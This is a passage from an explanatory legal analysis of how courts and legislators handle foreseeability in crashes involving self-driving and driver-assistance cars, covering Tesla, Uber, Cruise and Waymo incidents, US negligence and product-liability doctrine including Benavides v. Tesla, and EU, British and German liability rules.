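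Glare is a common road hazard, and human drivers had just crashed because of it in the same place. Tesla knew that glare could affect the system too, because it warned in its owner's manuals that bright light can interfere with the cameras. A person on foot on a highway is less common, but people do leave their cars after a crash.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's system in 2024 and escalated it in 2026. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility" until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, the system missed the loss of visibility or alerted the driver too late, and it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

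A system with poor perception is much more dangerous if it can't detect when its perception is poor. The driver is supposed to compensate for the system's weaknesses, but can't if the alert comes only a moment before a crash. Uber had relied on an inattentive operator in much the same way, although Tesla's driver was a customer, not a trained employee.

Tesla's reliance on cameras was a human engineering decision, and glare would not have blinded radar. Radar still might not have saved Story, because a system has to interpret what its sensors detect. The public findings do not show whether the camera, a learned network or the software that checks visibility failed, and they establish little about how many glare-related crashes Tesla knew of before this one. Tesla told investors in April 2026 that it had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem.

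Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and her lawyer confirmed in mid-2026 that the case had settled on undisclosed terms. As a result, no court decided what Tesla should have foreseen, unlike in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to a jury.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives the best answers that the public record allows about what each developer knew before the failure.

| Case | Kind of harm | Situation | Mechanism | Earlier warnings | Where the fault lay |
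|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Yes | Yes | The separate rules, but perhaps not their combined effect | Encounters with jaywalkers; operators using phones | Design rules and organisational choices, probably with a learned classifier |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Yes | In general terms | Apparently not | A forced fleet cut, over other problems | A programmed manoeuvre and missed detection; learned part undisclosed |
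| Waymo, towed truck | Yes | Towing, but apparently not this angle | Apparently not | The first collision, minutes before the second | Motion prediction, probably learned |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Yes | Yes, after the first collisions | Undisclosed | Repeated collisions and a federal investigation | Undisclosed |
| Waymo, school buses before the fix | Yes | Yes | Not until October 2025 | First known incident on 22 September | A new prediction method combined with an older feature; learned part undisclosed |
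| Waymo, school buses after the fix | Yes | Yes | Only in part | The recall, citations and the Austin district's letter | A remote worker's error in one case; otherwise undisclosed |
| Waymo, closed lanes in autumn 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only in part | 13 incidents in April and May, and a recall | Undisclosed |
| Waymo, power cut | Yes | Single dead lights, but apparently not a citywide surge | Apparently not | Cruise's stalled cars in 2023 | A confirmation procedure and limited remote staff |
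| Tesla, Arizona | Yes | Yes | Undisclosed | The manual's warning about bright light | Reliance on cameras and on the driver; learned part undisclosed |

In every case, developers knew what kind of harm could occur. They usually knew, at least in general terms, the situation in which it could occur, but they seldom knew the full mechanism. However, people searched for warnings in these cases after something had gone wrong, and a company with thousands of engineers and millions of miles of data will nearly always have a record that resembles a warning.

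Suppose a developer's staff record 2,000 safety concerns in a year, and five of them match later crashes. An investigator who starts from those crashes will find a warning for each one, even though only one in 400 of the recorded concerns matched a crash. To judge whether an engineer who saw the full list should have acted, the investigator would also need to know about the other 1,995 concerns, including how serious they looked at the time and how much it would have cost to deal with them. Developers don't normally publish such lists.

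The selection also gives a misleading impression of the companies. Waymo accounts for six of the nine rows partly because it runs so many driverless cars and must report their defects. Its overall rate of injury crashes is well below that of human drivers. Companies also write their own recall filings, which may leave out warnings that an outside investigator would have found.

Some of the evidence is less vulnerable to hindsight bias because someone acted on it before the harm occurred. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers before one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away at school times before the January incident. Waymo recalled its cars over problems in freeway construction zones months before eleven more incidents in closed lanes.

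## How do American courts decide whether a carmaker should have foreseen a harm?

A carmaker may foresee a kind of harm but not how it will happen. Whether it must then pay for that harm depends on the legal claim. Most American claims against carmakers rest on negligence, product liability or both, and foreseeability matters at different points in each. State law governs most of these disputes, so the answer can also vary by state.

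### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In a negligence case, foreseeability can matter in deciding whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, or whether the breach was a proximate cause of the harm. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and juries usually decide the other two questions.

The classic dispute about duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. Nothing on the outside showed that it contained fireworks. They exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the guards had breached no duty to her, because they could not have foreseen danger to someone so far away. William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone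 owes a duty of care to the world at large and that courts should limit liability afterwards, through proximate cause. He admitted that this limit was a matter of practical judgement, not logic.

Suppose a robotaxi stalls across a junction and delays an ambulance, and the patient dies. Under Cardozo's approach, a judge first asks whether the developer could have foreseen danger to a patient who was nowhere near the car. If the judge decides it could not, the case ends before reaching a jury. Under Andrews's approach, the case does not end at that stage, and the family argues about how closely the stall was connected with the death.

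Many states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, but some have stopped, including Arizona, whose Supreme Court dropped it in *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007). The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also recommends leaving foreseeability out of duty decisions so that judges leave the facts of a particular accident to juries, and courts in Iowa and Nebraska have followed that recommendation. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* identifies duty as the stage most in need of reform for autonomous AI.

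Duty is seldom in dispute after an ordinary collision. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wooden wheel collapsed and injured a man who had bought his car from a dealer, and Judge Cardozo held that the carmaker's duty extended beyond the dealer. A company that puts self-driving cars on city streets can obviously foresee danger to people there. The parties are more likely to argue about breach or proximate cause.

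### The burning rat

A ruling on proximate cause can depend on how specifically the court describes the accident. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recounts *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, a Mississippi case from 1949. A company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company argued that nobody could have foreseen a burning rat. The court held the company liable because an explosion is the kind of accident that makes it careless to use gasoline near a flame.

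Rane applies this reasoning to AI. Developers know that learned systems sometimes behave erratically, so erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, whatever form it takes. Rane also cites an English case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack that his neighbour repeatedly told him was a fire hazard. It burned down the neighbour's property, and the man argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to understand the danger. The court judged him by what a reasonable person would have known. In Rane's view, a developer can't excuse a crash by saying its system has always been erratic.

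This is a good answer to a developer whose only defence is surprise, but it doesn't show that the developer was careless. In *Daniels*, anyone could have said before the rat appeared that the company should use another cleaning fluid or turn off the heater. Foreseeing "erratic behaviour" doesn't identify a precaution in the same way. A developer that expects surprises may have tested its policy for months, kept the car to easy roads and fitted an independent emergency brake, and a jury could find that reasonable even though someone was hurt. Rane concludes that companies should deploy such systems only with reasonable precautions, if at all, which leaves room for this. "Erratic behaviour" is also so broad that it covers almost any accident. A court would do better to ask about something narrower, such as a failure to brake for a pedestrian.

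A developer might also argue that a superseding cause, meaning somebody or something else, broke the link between its carelessness and the injury. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* discusses a 1910 Kentucky case in which a railway negligently spilled gasoline from a derailed tank car. The court held that the railway would be liable if a man lighting a cigar ignited the gasoline by accident, but not if he did it on purpose. Some writers have suggested that a learning machine's unpredictable conduct could also be a superseding cause, and so protect its makers from liability.

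That suggestion conflicts with the rule that a defendant can't be excused by the very risk it should have guarded against. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, gave the example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and can't avoid liability for the mauling by blaming the tiger. The same reasoning should apply to a driving policy, since a developer has to test it because it might drive badly. The *Texas Law Review* note predicts that superseding cause will give way to comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the blame.

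### Pricing a precaution

To decide on breach, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution when B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand thought the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded harbour. The owner did not need to foresee which tug would cause the trouble.

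In the formula, foreseeability affects P, the probability of harm. If a reasonable person could not have foreseen a harm, they would have thought its probability was close to zero, and hardly any precaution would have seemed worthwhile. But a developer can estimate P from a crash rate without knowing in what situation or by what mechanism a crash will happen.

Suppose a repair costs $3 million and would prevent one serious injury every 50 million miles, and each injury is valued at $1 million. For a test fleet that will drive a million miles, the expected loss is $20,000, so it would not be negligent to leave the fault alone. For a fleet that will drive 200 million miles, the expected loss is $4 million, and the developer should pay for the repair. The software and the risk per mile are the same in both cases. (Judges rarely do this arithmetic, and juries usually hear only that they must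 decide what a reasonable person would have done.)

Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose using the formula to calculate whether a harm was foreseeable. Their example is a ball that rolls into a quiet street with a child running after it, which any driver should expect even if the developer has no data on it. They compare this with the same event on a busy highway:

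| | Neighbourhood | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the collision | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Chance of a death | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of a serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of no accident | 15% | 40% |
| Expected loss | $1,162,965 | $868,190 |
| Burden of stopping | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

The expected loss is based on average American crash costs of $1,869,000 for a death and $162,000 for a serious injury. It also includes $7,100 for no accident, which doesn't affect the result. The burden comes from the costs that the car's planning software assigns to different actions. In the neighbourhood, the software assigns 9,000 to carrying on and 37,000 to stopping abruptly, a difference of 28,000. On the highway, it assigns 36,000 to carrying on. It assigns 1,914,000 to stopping, because the vehicle behind would hit the car and might kill its passengers.

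The verdicts seem sensible as judgements about whether the car should have stopped, but they are weak evidence of whether the harm was foreseeable. In the highway example, the child's death is certain one second before the collision, yet the expected loss of $1,869,000 is still less than the burden of $1,878,000. The formula would therefore classify a certain death as unforeseeable. The numbers instead support the conclusion that braking hard might have been unreasonable, even if everyone could foresee the death.

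Units are another problem, because the burden is measured in the car's reward points and the loss in dollars. If a developer multiplied every number in the car's reward function by 42, the car would prefer the same actions as before, but the burden in the neighbourhood would rise to 1,176,000 and the child's death would become "unforeseeable". Kraus and colleagues accept that the values must be put on a common scale. Even in dollars, the result depends heavily on the value given to a life. At the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020, the expected loss on the highway would be about $5.2 million, and the death would count as foreseeable unless the passengers' lives in the burden were revalued as well.

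The neighbourhood example also starts at three seconds and the highway example at two. Using two seconds for both would raise the neighbourhood loss to $1,527,600, and using three for both would cut the highway loss to $379,480. Neither change would reverse a verdict if the burdens stayed the same, but an extra second might allow gentler braking and so reduce the burden. Kraus and colleagues chose two seconds for the highway partly because, at three, the car has detected the ball but does not yet predict an accident. The calculation that is supposed to settle what the car could foresee therefore already depends on a judgement about what it could foresee.

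Criminal negligence requires a worse lapse than civil negligence does. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced many states' laws, a person is criminally negligent if they fail to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) argue in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* that people who put a self-driving car on the road can't escape blame by calling it unpredictable, because they know that it is, but that only those who fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk should be criminally liable. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

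### When is a design defective?

In product liability, courts judge the car rather than the company's conduct. Florida uses two tests for defective design, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Neither test requires a manufacturer to make a product that can never hurt anyone.

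Courts have long accepted that carmakers can foresee crashes in general without foreseeing any particular one. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design cars for collisions, because crashing is not a car's intended use. A federal appeals court held that collisions are a frequent and foreseeable result of normal driving, and that the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. This precedent is unhelpful to makers of self-driving cars, because they can measure how often their cars crash.

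Cars that learn to drive from data could fare badly under the consumer-expectation test. Rane points out that AI researchers usually count errors, while consumers also care what kind of errors they are. A robotaxi might crash much less often than people do and still fail the test if it drove into something that any human driver would have avoided. But ordinary people may have no clear idea how safely a new and complicated machine should behave. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where everyday experience gives people a basis for their expectations.

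### What is an alternative design for a trained network?

A plaintiff who says a ladder needed a wider base can have an engineer draw one. Specifying a better driving policy is harder, because nobody sets a learned policy's parameters by hand. The plaintiff could propose different training data or a different reward function, but would then have to show what policy these would have produced.

If a network braked late for a person who stepped out from behind a van, an expert could add similar clips to the training data, retrain the network and run it on the sensor data from the crash. If the new network braked in time, that might be luck. Codevilla's team found that two networks with the same design and data could fail in different ways because of the random seed alone. A careful expert would therefore train several networks with the extra clips and several without them. If 18 of 20 networks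 with the clips stopped in time, compared with 3 of 20 without them, the clips probably made the difference. The expert would also have to check that the new networks were not more dangerous in other situations. All this requires the company's data, its simulator and a great deal of computing power, which few injured people could obtain or afford.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier product was defective. This limits their ability to present the developer's next software version as an alternative design. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. A judge may still admit the evidence for another reason, for example if the company denies that the repair was feasible.

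It is usually easier to propose a change outside the network, such as an independent emergency brake or a narrower operational design domain. An expert can explain how either would have worked without interpreting the network's parameters. There may therefore have been an alternative design for the car even if no alternative network is obvious.

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* also suggested treating mistakes in developing AI software as manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly welded joint, and a company can be liable for one even if it was careful. If unwanted learned behaviour counted as such a departure, an injured person would not have to prove a foreseeable risk or a better alternative design. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the argument because manufacturing defects affect particular items rather than a whole product line, and the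 plaintiffs had no evidence that this car's software differed from what Tesla intended. Her reasoning would make it hard to use the theory against a robotaxi fleet in which every car runs the same policy.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and controls the car's speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Autopilot limited its speed to 45 mph on roads of this kind, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction, and the car ran past a stop sign and a flashing red light into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe hit two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

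The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who, unlike a driver using Autopilot, had not chosen to use the system.

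Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate made four claims. In June 2025 Judge Bloom dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury hear the other two, for defective design and failure to warn. At that stage, a judge has to read disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so she decided only what a jury could reasonably conclude, not what Tesla knew.

The evidence that Tesla could have foreseen the danger was unusually specific. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, yet they could switch it on elsewhere. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. In a survey that Tesla commissioned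 in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

Tesla also had records of McGee's own driving. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. Tesla called these lockouts "strikeouts". After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three strikeouts. Another suggestion was to block Autopilot outside its operational design domain, as General Motors already did with Super Cruise. Neither change would have required Tesla to retrain a network.

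Tesla had substantial arguments in its defense. McGee admitted he knew he was responsible for watching the road and stopping at signs. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that people run that stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. Tesla also argued that industry guidance at the time left drivers to decide when to use such a system, and that there was no evidence any other car would have stopped.

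Judge Bloom held that none of this made McGee the only proximate cause as a matter of law, because an injury can have several. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. If a jury accepted that evidence, McGee's inattention would be part of the risk that Tesla should have reduced, much as the mauling was part of the risk of letting out Posner's tiger.

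On the failure-to-warn claim, the two sides reversed their usual positions on how broadly to describe the danger. Companies don't have to warn people about obvious dangers, so Tesla described the danger broadly, as driving without paying attention. Judge Bloom thought the court should ask the narrower question of whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She found that reasonable people could disagree, given the system's name and Tesla's public statements about it. Two days before the crash, for example, Elon Musk had predicted that human intervention would soon make the cars less safe.

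The case also went to trial without a settled explanation of why the emergency brake had not worked. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, could not determine whether Autopilot had suppressed the brake or the brake had failed independently, because the systems were closely connected and hard to interpret. The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the brake. Judge Bloom left those questions to the jury. The plaintiffs could argue that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off that road without explaining what the software had done internally.

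In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so what Tesla actually knew mattered as well as what it should have known. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it.

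Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agreed, a safety feature that only one rival used would be weaker evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The attorneys general of all three states want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to about $128 million, three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla does not deserve punishment because the jury put most of the blame on McGee.

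Even if the verdict survives, it will be only an indirect guide to driverless cars. The main arguments were about whether Tesla should have expected a person to misuse a driver-assistance system, and about warnings and restrictions that engineers could have written by hand. If the car had no driver, a court would have to look more closely at the driving policy. It might have to decide how specifically the developer should have foreseen a learned mistake, and whether a differently trained network counts as a reasonable alternative.

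### Cases that settle

Few courts have had the chance to answer those questions. Fortune (2025) reported that jury trials over Tesla crashes are rare because judges often dismiss the suits or the company settles them. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides*, according to Electrek (2026). The size of the verdict gives the company a reason to settle more readily in future.

In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. The terms are confidential, as are those in the case of the pedestrian killed in Arizona sun glare. Cruise also paid the woman its robotaxi dragged, and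 no court decided what the company should have foreseen. A settlement compensates the injured person, but it sets no precedent and can keep the company's test records out of public view. Companies have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the ones that reach a verdict may not be typical.

A suit over driving software can also depend on what the driver did. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the wall of a house near Houston and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that an automated driving system was on, and within a week her family sued him and Tesla, alleging defective design (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB has since found that he pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). If the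 case reaches a jury, the evidence may concern his actions more than anything the car had learned.

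## Can liability rules do without foreseeability?

Foreseeability affects most American claims against carmakers. European legislators have made compensation easier to get, either by requiring less proof or by making someone pay even if they did nothing wrong. Their rules avoid much of the argument about what the developer should have foreseen, though some of it comes back later.

### Software as a product

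The European Parliament and Council's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and requires each EU country to pass a matching law. A manufacturer must pay if its defective product kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys private data, however careful the manufacturer was. Software counts as a product, so an injured person can sue the company that trained the driving policy as well as the one that built the car. A company that develops robotaxis only for its own service is also a manufacturer.

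Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The injured person does not have to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. Calo thought that the family poisoned by the self-starting hybrid could not recover under strict liability because the category of harm was unforeseeable. Under the Directive, the family would need to show that people are entitled to expect a parked car not to fill their garage with exhaust, which should not be difficult.

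Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after it goes on the market. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council wrote that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The preamble guides judges but is not a rule, and the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective.

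For frozen driving policies, the rule on updates matters more. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. If a new release caused a fleet to drive past school buses, the developer could not escape liability by showing that the cars were safe when they entered service.

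The test for a defect still involves foreseeability, because courts have to consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". This includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. It would probably include a driver bending down to find a phone, as George McGee did in Florida. A manufacturer can't make a defective car legally safe by warning about everything that might go wrong.

Foreseeability also affects how long a manufacturer can face claims. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, but a "substantial modification" restarts the ten-year period. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, an update counts as substantial only if it increases or changes the hazard and alters the car's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to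 list as many future changes as it can in that assessment.

### Easier proof

An injured person may struggle to prove a defect in a learned system even if the company cooperates. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined this problem through the examples of a cleaning robot, a delivery drone and a classroom robot. They assumed that the company would hand over its documentation, training data and logs, and still concluded that lawmakers should ease the burden of proof.

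Under the Directive, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but a court must presume a defect or a causal link in the situations below. The car examples are invented.

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is plausible, but the company does not disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | The company withholds the sensor log |
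| The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | A defect | The car lacks a data recorder that the law requires |
| The car obviously malfunctioned in ordinary conditions | A defect | The car drives into a parked fire engine in clear daylight |
| The car has a defect that typically causes this kind of damage | A causal link | A car known to brake late hits a pedestrian |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or link is likely | A defect, a link or both | Nobody can explain why the network ignored a cyclist |

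Suppose a robotaxi hits a woman who stepped out from behind a van at dusk. She obtains the sensor log and the company's test records. Her expert finds that the car braked late in similar tests but can't prove that the same weakness caused this crash. Her lawyer relies on the last row of the table. She does not have to explain how the network works or how its design makes proof difficult.

If the judge thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that she is right, she would lose in a country that normally demands near certainty. With the presumption, she wins unless the company rebuts it, which it might do by running the frozen policy on the log and showing that no car could have stopped in time.

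Under the second row, the parties may still have to argue about foreseeability. For example, a lawyer who relies on a breach of UN Regulation 157's ban on collisions must first show that the collision was reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

These presumptions do not determine how safe a self-driving car should be. A court might compare the car with a careful human driver, an average human driver or another self-driving car. The Directive rules out only the argument that a car is defective just because a better car, or a better version of its software, exists.

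### When nobody could have discovered the defect

A manufacturer can still avoid liability through the development risk defence if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. This defence resembles a claim that the harm was unforeseeable, but it is much harder to establish. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so what the company itself or a typical competitor knew is irrelevant.

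The date at which knowledge is judged may also move. The defence refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period" in which the manufacturer controlled it, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer can send updates. The preamble's explanation of the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a discovery published two years after launch could defeat the defence, though a developer could argue that ignorance at launch is enough.

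A failure that a known test would have exposed should not qualify for the defence. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have predicted or explained it. For example, engineers can discover that a car brakes late by testing its frozen policy in a simulation with a pedestrian behind a van.

The outcome is less clear when the method is known but the failure is extremely hard to find. Suppose a driving policy fails to detect a pedestrian only when a mirrored shopfront, low sun and a reflective coat combine in a particular way, and a simulator would produce that scene once in ten billion runs. On a literal reading of the Directive, existing knowledge allowed the developer to discover the defect. The developer would reply that knowledge nobody could obtain in practice is not accessible. The Directive sets no limit on the cost or amount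 of testing, which favours the injured person, but no court has yet applied the new text.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem under the 1985 rules. In 2001, the English High Court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Some were infected before a screening test for the virus existed, but doctors already knew that some donated blood carried it. The court rejected the defence because the risk was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in a 1995 case about a reused mineral-water bottle that exploded and injured a child.

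That reasoning puts developers of driving policies at risk of liability, because they know that their cars will fail in some situations they haven't found. Those that follow ISO 21448 also estimate the remaining risk. A developer could answer that the blood and the bottle were bad items in an otherwise sound product line, while every car in its fleet has the same flaw. It could also describe the defect narrowly, as a reaction to mirrored shopfronts in low sun rather than a failure to detect pedestrians.

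The answer may also depend on the country. Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Any country may remove the defence for a particular category of products if this is proportionate and serves the public interest, so a government could remove it for self-driving cars alone.

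### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. (The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, gives 9 December, which was later corrected.) Cars already on the road stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification could bring one under the new law.

Many countries were late in passing laws to implement the Directive. About four months before the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had prepared draft laws. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until a country passes its law,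 an injured person there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Such claims still matter because the product rules have gaps. If a robotaxi wrecks a delivery company's van, for example, the company has to rely on other national law, because the new Directive compensates only people and excludes property used solely for work.

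Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back the rules.

### Making the insurer or keeper pay first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person need not prove a defect or anyone's carelessness, but must show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident. That could still lead to an argument about how the vehicle drove. If a cyclist swerves into a robotaxi that is keeping to its lane, a court might decide that the robotaxi was present but did not cause the accident.

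After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Foreseeability matters again at this stage, because the insurer may have to prove negligence or a defect. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives manufacturers a version of the state-of-knowledge defence, which depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". If the defence succeeds, the pedestrian keeps the compensation and the insurer bears the loss, which it can pass on through premiums.

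The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 governs permission to use self-driving cars. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A careful driver slows down near a school because a child might run out, so this standard requires the car to anticipate hazards on the road, but it does not require the developer to have predicted each mistake the car might make. A car's failure to meet the standard also does not decide whether the insurer pays a victim.

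Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must pay if the vehicle's operation kills or injures someone, whoever or whatever was driving. The keeper's compulsory insurance normally covers this. In 2017, legislators doubled the liability limit for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident when an automated system is driving.

The keeper can escape liability in a case of force majeure, which German courts define partly by foreseeability. The event must come from outside the operation of the vehicle and be impossible to foresee or prevent even with the greatest care. A landslide might qualify, but a driving policy's mistake should not, however strange, because it comes from the operation of the car.

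German legislators have considered using this approach more widely, in a government bill that would extend keeper liability to e-scooters so that injured people can claim compensation more easily (Hausding, 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*).

### Treating the car like an employee

Employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers themselves were careful. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, would apply this rule, called vicarious liability, to machines that learn. A court would first judge the car's outward behaviour as if a person had been driving, without needing to examine its neural network. A car that missed a stop sign and hit a pedestrian would have driven negligently if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign and avoided the collision.

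The court would then consider whether the mistake was one of the characteristic risks of using the car. Huberman takes this step from cases about employees, such as *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken coastguard seaman returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, causing the ship to fall against the dock and damage it. The government had to pay, although nobody could have predicted that particular act, because damage by seamen crossing the dock was a risk of running the ship. It would not have had to pay if he had damaged something in the street on his way back.

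This would work well for an ordinary crash, since bad driving is a characteristic risk of a self-driving car. It works less well for Calo's hybrid. Huberman accepts that carbon monoxide poisoning may fall outside the risks of driving, in which case the family would again receive nothing. A court could avoid that result by defining the car's task to include storing and using energy. But it would then be choosing how broadly to describe the task, and courts make the same kind of choice when they decide what was foreseeable.

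Comparing the car with a human driver can also let a developer off too easily. A car with lidar may detect a person on an unlit road whom no human driver would see. If its policy ignores the detection and the car hits the person, the car has committed no wrong under Huberman's test, because a reasonable human would have done no better. The result could be different under the EU's test, because the public may be entitled to expect a car with lidar to use it.

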